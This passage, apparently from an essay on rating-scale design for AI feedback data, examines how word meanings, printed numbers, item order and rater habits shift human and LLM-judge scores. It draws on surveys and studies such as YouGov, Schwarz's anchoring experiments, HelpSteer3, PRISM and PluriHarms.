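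| excellent | 8.95 | 8.67 | 4% |
| average | 5.09 | 5.43 | no share would explain it |
| mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 | about 0% |
| very bad | 1.76 | 2.22 | 7% |
| terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 | 7% |
| appalling | 1.34 | 2.64 | 18% |
| abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 | 18% |

Britons and Americans don't even rank the words in the same order. "Abysmal" is the worst of the 40 words in Britain, but YouGov found that "very bad" was the worst in America. A scale that put "abysmal" below "very bad" would therefore have the two words in the wrong order for the average American.

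Some of the gap may come from people who took 0 to be the good end of the scale. YouGov doesn't report how many people made this mistake, but the averages limit how common it can have been. If Americans understand "abysmal" exactly as Britons do, someone who reads the scale backwards will score it at about 8.8 instead of 1.2, and 18% of Americans would have had to do so to raise the average to 2.55. But "perfect" could then have averaged no more than about 8.4 in America, even if everyone else had given it a 10. Its actual average was 8.75, so backwards reading can't explain the whole gap.

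An error rate of around one in twenty would fit most of the other gaps at the ends of the scale. It can't explain "average", because backwards answers would have lowered that score slightly, and the American score is higher. For "abysmal" and "appalling", some Americans may have been unsure what the words meant and chosen a number near the middle.

The survey also can't separate what people mean by a word from how they use numbers. Britons gave lower average scores than Americans did to 28 of the 31 words that scored below 8 in both countries, but higher ones to eight of the top nine. Smith treats this as support for the stereotype that Britons are less enthusiastic, except about the very best things. It could also mean that Britons are more willing to use the ends of a 0 to 10 scale, whatever the word.

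In Britain, the average rating for "bad" is 2.40 points below the middle of the scale, while "good" is only 1.92 above it. "Very bad", "pretty bad" and "really bad" are also farther from the middle than the same phrases with "good". "Below average" and "above average", at 3.38 and 6.62, are equally far from it. A developer who codes "bad" as −1 and "good" as +1 treats them as equally far from neutral, unlike the average British respondent.

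The middle of a rating scale needs a label too, and some words fit it better than others. Two thirds of Britons scored "average" at exactly 5, compared with 46% for "OK" and 33% for "not bad". "OK" also leans positive, with an average score of 5.51.

### The elastic ruler

"Very strong" means near the top of the range for the thing described, whether that is a cup of tea or an earthquake. The taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk compares intensity words to marks on an elastic ruler. The marks stay in the same order, but the ruler stretches or shrinks to fit the subject. In ratings of AI outputs, a "very bad" limerick and "very bad" advice about a drug dose may both get a 1, although the advice could kill someone.

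What a speaker means by an intensity word also depends on their experience, which is harder for a listener to notice. *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* argues that people wrongly assume "strong" means the same intensity for everyone. If one group uses the word for a more intense sensation than another group does, comparing their words can make a real difference between them look smaller, disappear or appear reversed.

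Taste shows the problem well because people differ in what they can taste. Some people, known as super-tasters, find a bitter chemical called PROP intense, while others barely notice it. Suppose that, on some common measure, PROP has an intensity of 60 for super-tasters and 40 for everyone else. If both groups used the same rating scale, their ratings would be 60 and 40. But super-tasters have had more intense tastes all their lives, so they may use "very strong" to mean something stronger. If their scale is stretched by 20%, they will rate PROP at 50, and the difference between the groups will look half as large as it is. If it is stretched by 50%, they will rate PROP at 40, and the difference will disappear. If it is stretched by 100%, they will rate PROP at 30 and seem to taste it less than other people do.

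*Human Tongue Electrophysiological Response to Oleic Acid* describes a way to sort people that avoids some of this trouble. Volunteers rate the intensity of PROP and salt, each at three concentrations. Those who rate PROP lower than salt count as non-tasters, those who rate it higher count as super-tasters, and those whose ratings overlap count as medium tasters. Each volunteer uses the same ruler for both substances, so stretching it doesn't change which rating is higher. The study uses salt because salt ratings don't vary with taster status in this procedure. This doesn't quite prove that salt tastes the same to everyone, since super-tasters might taste it more strongly and also have a longer ruler. *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* recommends comparing the sensation with an unrelated standard instead.

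For AI feedback, this argument is a reason to prefer comparisons made by one person. The range of quality that a rater's scale covers doesn't affect whether they rank response A above response B, but it does affect whether they call A "slightly better" or "much better". It also affects every grade that a developer averages across raters or groups of raters.

Researchers can partly correct for unequal spacing, which is a separate problem from stretching. Taste researchers use a scale with unequally spaced labels. On the version in *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends*, "weak" is at 5.8, "moderate" at 16, "strong" at 35, "very strong" at 53 and "strongest sensation of any kind" at 100. Coding the first four labels from 1 to 4 would make "very strong" four times as intense as "weak", but on this scale it is about nine times as intense. "Very" multiplies "strong" by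 about 1.5, much as it did "good" in the British survey, although that may be a coincidence. The top label also reduces stretching, because people judge a taste against sensations of any kind, not only other tastes. That makes comparisons between super-tasters and other people fairer, as long as the strongest sensation each group has in mind is about equally intense.

### How the other labels change a word

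YouGov asked people to score words one at a time, but raters choose a word from a short list, and they may go more by its place in the list than by its meaning. In October 2019, MeasuringU, a user research firm, asked 213 Americans how satisfied they were with retailers such as IKEA, using a five-point scale. Everyone answered once with "very satisfied" and "very dissatisfied" at the ends and once with "extremely" in place of "very". Of 520 pairs of answers, 92.3% were identical. With "extremely", 4.2% were lower and 3.5% were higher, and the averages differed by only 0.01 points.

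So "extremely" may be stronger than "very" when people compare the words, but someone looking for the top box will probably tick it whichever word is on it. The scale also had numbers printed next to its labels, which gave people another reason to ignore the adverb. And people are used to being asked how satisfied they are with a shop, so they may answer out of habit. The result might not hold for harm ratings with long definitions.

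A word's position can also change from one list to another. *How good is good* compares two common questions about health, one with the options "very good", "good", "moderate", "bad" and "very bad", and the other with "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor". "Very good" is the best answer on the first list but the second best on the other, and "good" drops from second place to the middle. A person in perfect health has to choose "very good" on the first list and would presumably choose "excellent" on the second. A developer who pools ratings from two such scales would be wrong to give "very good" the same number in both, even if every rater understood the phrase identically.

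Engineers who test audio and video quality commonly code the labels "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" and "bad" from 5 to 1 and average the codes. This treats the steps between labels as equal, which can be roughly checked against the British survey. There, "excellent" averaged 8.95, "good" 6.92 and "bad" 2.60. Four equal steps from "excellent" to "bad" would be 1.59 points each, but the step from "excellent" to "good" is 2.03, and the other three average 1.44. On these figures, the usual codes understate how much better "excellent" is than "good". However, the survey respondents scored isolated words, and listeners who hear a series of recordings may spread their answers more evenly over the five labels.

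Translation can also change the spacing between labels. Keller, Ware and colleagues studied the answer labels of a widely used health questionnaire in 13 countries. Judges in each country marked a point on a 10-centimeter line to show, for example, where "good" falls between "poor" and "excellent". This task measures the distance between translated labels as well as their order. The groups ranged from 10 to 117 judges, so the positions for the smallest group would be rather imprecise. A developer with raters in several languages could run the same task before assigning the same number to every translation of "good".

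### Intensity words in a language model

Language models also have to turn intensity words into numbers, for instance when a user asks an agent to "slightly increase" a budget. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten such adverbs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with 30 runs for each. He told the model that architects should spend, for example, "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and it had to set the share of time as a number.

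The ten adverbs produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have taken the word as advice to keep things moderate.

When Tabach also told the model the current share, that number usually mattered more than the adverb. If the share was 0 or 5%, the stronger adverbs led to answers about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. If it was 75%, all ten adverbs led to a median answer of 80%. This makes some sense, because a share of 75% leaves little room for a drastic increase. But it also means Cliff's multipliers would describe the model poorly, since "drastically" loses its extra effect when the share is already high.

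These results come from one model and one artificial task, and Tabach chose the order of the adverbs himself without checking it against human answers. They don't show how an LLM judge would grade a response, but they give developers a reason to check whether a judge treats "slightly better" and "somewhat better" as different before putting both on a scale.

### When recoding reverses a ranking

Suppose five raters grade two responses. Response X gets "very good" from three of them and "very bad" from two. Response Y gets "OK" from all five. With codes of 5 for "very good", 3 for "OK" and 1 for "very bad", the averages are

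X: (3 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 3.4

Y: (5 × 3) / 5 = 3.0

and X wins. With the British survey averages as codes, they are

X: (3 × 7.90 + 2 × 1.76) / 5 = 5.44

Y: (5 × 5.51) / 5 = 5.51

and Y wins. No rater has changed an answer, and both sets of codes keep the words in the same order.

The result depends on where "OK" falls between the other two phrases. X has three "very good" grades out of five, so its average is always 60% of the way from "very bad" to "very good". Y's average equals the value of "OK". The usual codes put "OK" 50% of the way up, and the British averages put it at 61%, just above X's average.

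The earlier reversal between two models needed a lopsided set of invented codes, but this example shows that averages from a real survey can be enough to reverse a ranking. It doesn't prove that Y is the better response, because the gap is only 0.07 points. X would win again if the British average for "very good" were 8.02 instead of 7.90, or if the middle option had been "average", at 5.09, and raters had used it in the same way. Sampling error alone could also produce a gap of this size. If 1,000 people had scored each word and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.06.

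The example also doesn't show how often recoding would reverse a ranking in real data. The ranking reverses here because raters disagree about X but agree about Y. If four raters had called X "very good" and one "very bad", X's average would be 80% of the way from "very bad" to "very good", and Y could rank higher only if "OK" were placed above that point. Recoding is therefore most likely to reverse a ranking when a response that some raters love and others hate is compared with one that everyone finds acceptable.

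A developer could also count preferences instead of averaging the codes. If the same five raters graded both responses, three rated X above Y and two rated Y above X, so the developer would choose X under either set of codes. But the count would not show that two raters thought X was very bad.

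## Do the numbers printed on a scale change the answers?

In the last example, the developer changed the codes after the raters had finished, so the answers stayed the same. But many scales have numbers printed next to the words, and raters see both while they decide. Researchers call the influence of these numbers on the answers numeric anchoring.

The classic test is in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991). In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw a ladder of 11 numbers with "not at all successful" at the bottom and "extremely successful" at the top. For some people the numbers ran from 0 to 10, and for the others from −5 to 5. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose the midpoint or a lower number, compared with 13% on the −5 to 5 ladder. With both ladders recoded as 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 for the first group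 and 7.3 for the second.

| Position on the ladder | 0 to 10 | −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| below the midpoint | 14% | 4% |
| at the midpoint (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| one or two steps above it | 34% | 32% |
| three or more steps above it | 29% | 53% |
| undecided | 3% | 2% |

About half of the 21-point gap comes from the midpoint itself, which people chose less than half as often when its number was 0.

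### Failure, or no success?

Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what "not at all successful" meant. The phrase suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a −5, because the 0 in the middle of that scale already stands for the absence of success. Someone with no great successes or failures might therefore choose a number below the midpoint (4) on the scale that starts at 0 and a number above it (1) on the scale that starts at −5.

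People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues gave 101 German students an anonymous questionnaire. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and half rated their parents'. The −5 to 5 scale raised the average for the students' own success from 5.96 to 7.38, and for their parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13. If this dislike were the cause, the parents' ratings should have risen much less. They rose slightly less, but the groups were too small to show whether that difference was real, and students may want to flatter their parents too.

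The third experiment gave participants little reason to flatter anyone. Twenty-two students read a stranger's answer to a question about satisfaction with their health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 1.0 visits if the stranger had chosen 1 on a 0 to 10 scale, but 2.2 if the stranger had chosen −4, the same position on a −5 to 5 scale. A question about failed exams gave a similar result. The sample was tiny, but this is the most direct evidence that the numbers change the meaning of the words. It also suggests that a developer who reads an average harm or quality score of −3 may picture something worse than one who reads the equivalent 2.

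### When the effect reverses

Later experiments confirmed that the numbers matter, but not always in the same direction. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) describes a 1995 replication in which O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues asked how entertaining television adverts were compared with the programmes. The ends of the scale were "much less" and "much more", so the bottom clearly meant the opposite of the top. Negative numbers still pushed answers upward. The explanation above does not easily account for this, because the labels left little ambiguity for the numbers to resolve. The result suggests that people also avoid negative numbers for other reasons. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, also found an upward shift when −3 to 3 replaced 1 to 7.

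Bottoni and Aizpurua later found the reverse. Their experiment, part of a 2015 survey of more than 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, used five questions about the effects of climate change, with answers from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the question about people in the world, 82% of those with the −5 to 5 scale chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 71% of those with the 0 to 10 scale. The averages for all five questions were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower on the −5 to 5 scale. The German survey's published percentages imply a gap of about half a standard deviation in the other direction.

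Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to stress how serious climate change is. Another possible explanation applies to both surveys. If a 0 in the middle means "no success" or "no effect", people who lean even slightly to one side may choose a number on that side instead. Most Germans felt fairly successful, so they would move up, while most people in the later survey expected climate change to do harm, so they would move down. In both surveys, fewer people chose the midpoint when it was 0. The television result fits this explanation only if most viewers preferred the adverts to the programmes, which seems doubtful.

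These effects may be weaker on the scales that AI developers use. The German and climate surveys put words only at the ends of an 11-point scale. Toepoel and Dillman (2011), in *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, changed the numbers and colors on a five-point scale and found an effect only when the points between the ends had no labels. When every point had its own phrase, people seem to have relied on the words. Most of the rating scales described so far also have a phrase for every point, so their numbers probably have small effects.

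### Numbers without a minus sign

Positive numbers can also shift answers. Pew Research Center's *On a scale from 1 to 10* describes a 2017 telephone experiment in which people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom placed their politics on a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. Some heard the scale numbered from 0 to 6 and others from 1 to 7.

People were no less willing to call themselves extreme left when that answer was numbered 0 instead of 1. But in all three countries, more people placed themselves somewhere on the left when the scale ran from 1 to 7 than when it started at 0. In France, the share rose from 35% to 49%, according to Mother Jones' *There's a Bigger Difference Between 0 and 1 Than You Think* (2019).

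In France and Germany, 3 was the most common answer on both a 0 to 6 scale, where it is the center, and a 1 to 7 scale, where it counts as center-left. Pew Research Center thinks some people find the middle by halving the top number. Half of 6 is 3, but half of 7 is 3.5, so people looking for the center of the 1 to 7 scale may choose either 3 or 4.

The change affected the size of each political group much more than the beliefs of its members. People on the left gave broadly similar answers about parties, religion and immigration whichever scale they used. New numbers may likewise change the share of AI responses that count as "good" without much changing what those responses have in common.

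A 1 to 10 scale has the same problem, since its true middle is 5.5. *Item nonresponse and the 10 point response scale in telephone surveys* found that such scales led to many more skipped questions than 0 to 10 scales. The fewest people skipped when the scale ran from 0 to 10 and the interviewer described 5 as the midpoint.

### The pull of an earlier number

The numbers on a scale are at least part of the question, but even an unrelated number can change people's answers. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The wheel couldn't have changed the meaning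 of "percentage", so the number must have influenced the estimates themselves, perhaps as a starting point.

Raters usually see one item after another, and the previous item can affect the next grade. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied online workers who had graded machine translations from Spanish to English on a 100-point slider. Grades were 0.18 standard deviations lower for translations that followed a low-scoring one than for those that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging the grades of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order.

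That comparison probably overstates the effect, because it doesn't account for the quality of the translation being graded. When Mathur and colleagues accounted for quality, a reliable worker's grade rose by only about 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the previous grade. The effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last third, perhaps because workers were still deciding how to use the slider.

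Earlier items can also push later answers in the opposite direction. After excluding workers who gave the same answer every time, Mathur and colleagues found that the rest were less likely to repeat their previous answer in two tasks with only two possible answers. A very good item may make the next one look worse, or workers may expect the answers to alternate. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to rate texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that annotators' judgments depended on the order of the items.

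Little of this evidence concerns AI feedback directly. The translation workers graded a machine's output, but none of these annotators compared two chatbot answers, and a side-by-side comparison may weaken the influence of the previous item. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, which keeps the errors from all being in the same direction. But with only two or three raters per item, much of the error would remain in the individual label.

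### When an LLM judge sees an earlier score

Language models now supply many labels, and some systems ask a model to grade a revised answer while the previous grade is still in its prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how this affects the grades given by eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers labeled the text as a revision in the prompt and added an attempt number and a previous score, which they chose at random from below the pass mark.

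Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw this information. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1's grade for one story fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the number itself were lowering the grade, 1.0 should have lowered it more than 3.9 did.

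The model may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. That would be reasonable if the score were real, and nothing indicated to the model that it was random. On a different text, however, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, so the size of the score can also affect the grade.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check marketing messages for prohibited content. Showing it a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. When instructed to ignore earlier judgments, it was 74% accurate with or without the wrong label. The same instruction didn't reduce the drop in a test with numerical grades, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

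### One text on 16 scales

An LLM judge can also change its answer when only the scale changes. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and with or without decimals.

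To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Jo and colleagues then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. On average, a text's converted score differed by about 0.10 between the two scales. When they divided the range into three equal categories, such as "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic", about 20% of texts changed category.

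Rounding makes some of this movement unavoidable. On a three-point scale without decimals, the only possible converted scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's true judgments were spread evenly, rounding them to those values would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured when they removed the decimals from three-point scales. On a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.01, but the measured shift was 0.078. Models can also give different scores when asked the same question twice, and the 0.10 includes that variation, so it overstates the effect of the scale itself by an unknown amount.

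When the models rated comments for toxicity, changing one feature of the scale moved 29 to 40% of the comments into a different category, compared with 8 to 10% of the film reviews. Negative numbers had the largest effect. On scales that allowed decimals, the models rated 47 to 52% of comments as extremely toxic when the scale had negative numbers, and 12 to 22% when it didn't.

The models seem to have used 0 to mean "not toxic" wherever it appeared on the scale, even though the prompt included an instruction to give harmless comments the lowest score. Suppose a model gives a harmless comment 0 and a mildly rude one 2. On a 0 to 10 scale, the converted scores are 0 and 0.2, and both comments count as not toxic. On a −5 to 5 scale, they are 0.5 and 0.7, so the harmless comment counts as moderately toxic and the rude one as extremely toxic. People in the German survey also seem to have treated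 0 as the absence of the quality being rated.

Jo and colleagues then gave the models a detailed rubric, which for toxicity covered insults, threats, profanity and other kinds of abuse. The scores still moved almost as much, which suggests that the problem lies in how models turn a judgment into a number rather than in vague criteria. More reasoning helped a little. When three of the models were switched from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, the share of texts that changed category because of negative numbers fell by 2.6 percentage points.

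### Is 0 to 5 the best range?

If the scale changes a judge's scores, a developer might choose the scale on which models agree best with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. They measured agreement between the average human grade and the average model grade with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two always match.

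| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 5 scale came out best, but its lead over 0 to 100 is small. Oddly, the 0 to 10 scale did worst, so shorter scales are not always better. Among the human raters, the six men agreed less on the 0 to 10 scale (0.836) than on the 0 to 5 scale (0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. A few people who used the 0 to 10 scale differently could explain much of the result.

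The best scale also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, agreement was 0.570 with the 0 to 10 scale and 0.517 with the 0 to 5 scale. MT-Bench is the closest of the six tasks to ordinary chatbot feedback, but it contributed only 25 items, so the order of the two scales could easily change with another sample. A 0 to 5 scale is a reasonable default, and a developer with some human grades can check whether it suits the task.

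### Numbers for preferences and for harm

A preference between two responses can go either way, with a tie in the middle. Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative and positive numbers for questions like this, so codes from −3 to 3 suit it well. The codes can't affect raters if the software hides them, and if they are visible, the phrase beside each number should limit their effect.

"Response 1 is much better" has the code −3, which puts a minus sign next to praise. This could push raters who avoid negative numbers toward Response 2. If raters instead choose answers farther from 0 in whichever direction they lean, their preferences will look stronger than they would on a scale without negative numbers. Showing some pairs in both orders would reveal a bias toward Response 2, but not exaggerated preferences in both directions.

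In HelpSteer3, the LLM judge used codes from 1 to 6 instead. Half of 6 is 3, which stands for "Response 1 is slightly better". A judge that found the middle by halving the top number, as some French and German respondents seem to have done, would favor Response 1 when the two responses were equally good. A language model may not do this, but swapping the order of the responses is an easy way to check.

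Harm is different because it has no natural opposite on the same scale. The lowest point should mean no harm, and Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for this kind of quality. On a harm scale from −2 to 2, some raters would give harmless answers a −2, as the developer intended, but others would give them a 0 and save the negative numbers for answers that do some good.

The experiments don't show whether the lowest point should be 0 or 1. In the study by Jo and colleagues, the shorter scales without negative numbers started at 1 and the longer ones at 0, so the starting number changed along with the length. If the developer plans to add up the scores, 0 is better because harmless answers then add nothing to the total. If "not at all harmful" is coded as 1 and "extremely harmful" as 5, 100 harmless answers have a total harm score of 100, the same as 20 extremely harmful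 ones.

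## Do raters use the same words in the same way?

Even on a carefully designed scale, each rater has to decide where one word stops and the next begins. In a common account, the rater first forms a private impression of how far apart two responses are in quality, then picks the phrase whose range covers that impression. The points at which the rater switches phrases are that rater's thresholds.

### One judgment, two labels

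Suppose two raters both feel that Response 2 beats Response 1 by 1.2 units on some common measure of quality, but have different thresholds:

| | slightly better | better | much better | Phrase for a gap of 1.2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | above 1.0 | much better | 3 |
| Second rater | up to 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 | above 2.0 | better | 2 |

The two raters' stored labels differ although their judgments are identical. Matching labels can be just as misleading. If the first rater sees a gap of 1.2 and the second sees a gap of 2.4, both will choose "much better", and the data will show perfect agreement even though the second gap is twice as large.

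The second rater's thresholds are exactly twice the first rater's, so stretching the first rater's scale would make the two match. But raters can also differ in a single threshold. Someone might use "slightly better" and "better" like everyone else but save "much better" for pairs in which one response is dangerous. Stretching or shrinking that rater's whole scale wouldn't correct for this.

Which response a rater prefers is safer to compare across raters than how strongly they prefer it. A tie option removes some of this advantage, because each rater then has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

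### Do strong preferences last longer?

A rater's impressions also vary from day to day. If the impression of each response can shift by up to 0.3 units in either direction, the rater will sometimes reverse the choice when the gap between two responses is 0.2, but never when it is 1.2. We would therefore expect raters to repeat a "much better" choice more reliably than a "slightly better" one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first marked one "much better"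 (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had first marked one "slightly better" (58.6%).

The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if strength made no difference. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the people who didn't repeat their choice may have picked that instead of switching sides. Someone picking at random from the five options would land on the original side 40% of the time, so 58.6% is further above chance than it may look. The 73.9% is perhaps more worrying, because about a quarter of the strong preferences weren't repeated three days later.

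The researchers nevertheless treated the "slightly better" answers as too unreliable and based their reward model on 291 clear preferences. If raters have different thresholds for calling a preference clear, dropping the "slightly better" answers removes more judgments from raters with high thresholds, even when all raters see the same gaps.

Raters have their own thresholds for using each phrase, but there is some evidence that the phrases still carry shared information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to test whether the strength of some raters' preferences predicted the choice of another rater, whose answer was held back. When the other raters agreed on which response was better, the held-back rater was more likely to agree with them when their labels were stronger. The test doesn't show that the steps between phrases are equal,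 and it can't distinguish a larger gap in quality from a pair that is easier to judge.

*ResponseRank* (2025) found that raters' stated strength of preference helped train a reward model, but agreement between raters helped more. One likely reason is that stated strength depends on what each rater means by "slight", while measuring agreement only requires knowing which response each rater preferred.

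### Two contractors, two patterns

Raters on the same team may share thresholds, particularly if the same company trained them. Wang and colleagues noticed that in HelpSteer3, Scale AI's labels peak at "better" in both directions, while Translated's multilingual labels peak near no difference. Shared thresholds within each team could explain this contrast, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

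The multilingual and coding prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, while the other prompts came from a newer collection. If ShareGPT's prompts were the reason the multilingual labels peak near no difference, the coding labels should peak there too, but they peak at "better". This suggests that the contractors' habits are the cause. However, code that runs is plainly better than code that doesn't, so the coding responses may really have differed more in quality.

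HelpSteer2, the previous release, is evidence for the opposite view. It used English prompts from ShareGPT, excluding coding prompts, and its most common labels are also near "no difference". This is consistent with ordinary ShareGPT prompts being easy.

The rules for combining answers may exaggerate the contrast. Raters can't choose a tie, and the rules drop a pair if its ratings differ by more than 2 points. A final label of 0, which means a tie, can therefore arise only when all three raters say "slightly better" but split two to one over which response they mean. If three bolder raters split in the same way but say "better", their answers are 4 points apart, so the rules drop the pair instead of recording a tie.

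The cleanest test would have both contractors' raters judge the same pairs. A cheaper test could use the helpfulness grades that raters gave before comparing the responses. The instructions allow both "slightly better" and "better" for a one-point difference in grades, so a developer could check which phrase each contractor's raters usually chose in that case. A clear difference between the contractors would suggest that their raters have different habits in using the phrases, although the check would miss any habit that also affected the grades.

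### Country, language and personal habit

Another possible explanation is that people in some countries are more reluctant to use strong words. About 57% of the general raters were in the United States, compared with 6% of the multilingual raters, whose largest group was in China (13%).

The coding raters are evidence against this as the main cause. Only 25% of them were in the United States, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, yet their labels have the same two peaks as the general raters' labels. A shared contractor and instructions may have mattered more than nationality, at least for people working in English.

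Individuals also have habits of their own. Some use the ends of almost any scale, while others stay near the middle or are generous to everything. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, looked for such habits in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, he fitted a straight line that relates the rater's score s to a reward model's score r for the same answer:

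s = α × r + β

The offset β is the rater's baseline, and the slope α is how far the rater's score moves when the reward model's score rises by 1. Suppose two raters both have an offset of 50, but one has a slope of 20 and the other a slope of 5. If the reward model gives an answer a score of 2, the first rater's predicted score is 90 and the second's is 60.

Using a separate line for each rater, pulled partway toward the average line, reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. On this evidence, raters differ more in how generous they are than in how much of the scale they use. Neither habit explains most of the variation, since the remaining error is still large. A low slope could mean that a rater avoids the extremes or that their tastes differ from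 the reward model's.

Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the lines. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. A developer who knows a rater's region or fluency therefore still knows little about how that rater uses numbers, and would need some of the rater's own scores to find out.

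This result is weaker evidence about first languages, because two fluent English speakers may have learned different conventions for praise in their first languages. Grouping raters by broad region can also hide differences between countries. PRISM's raters used a numerical scale, so the result doesn't show whether people from different countries read "slightly better" in the same way.

### Can a consistent rater be answering a different question?

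A rater can have steady thresholds and still judge the wrong quality. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each rater could give the same answer the same score a week later, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, developers would have to interview the raters or look for items on which groups of raters differ even though they agree on most others.

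Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings have a more basic fault, because people often give them without having a real opinion. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one to a real but unsettled view. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. This test is reasonable for a greeting, but a careless rater could produce the same scores as one with no opinion. The 44 cases were also selected because the scores differed, so the breakdown can't show how common each problem is.

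Ghafouri and colleagues ran a larger test using *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of a 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Participants placed everything else between these examples according to their own values.

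Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random from that person. The researchers then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by about 13 points.

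The detailed results imply smaller effects than 13 points and 18.6%. The more consistent half of the raters scored 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The classifications come from a simulation that drew five raters at a time and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent ones changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the 17 and the 11.

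Even 11% is a large share to depend on which raters a developer keeps. But Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift in scores can easily change the majority. Ordinary safety data has more clear-cut cases, so it would probably change less.

### Inconsistent, or more discriminating?

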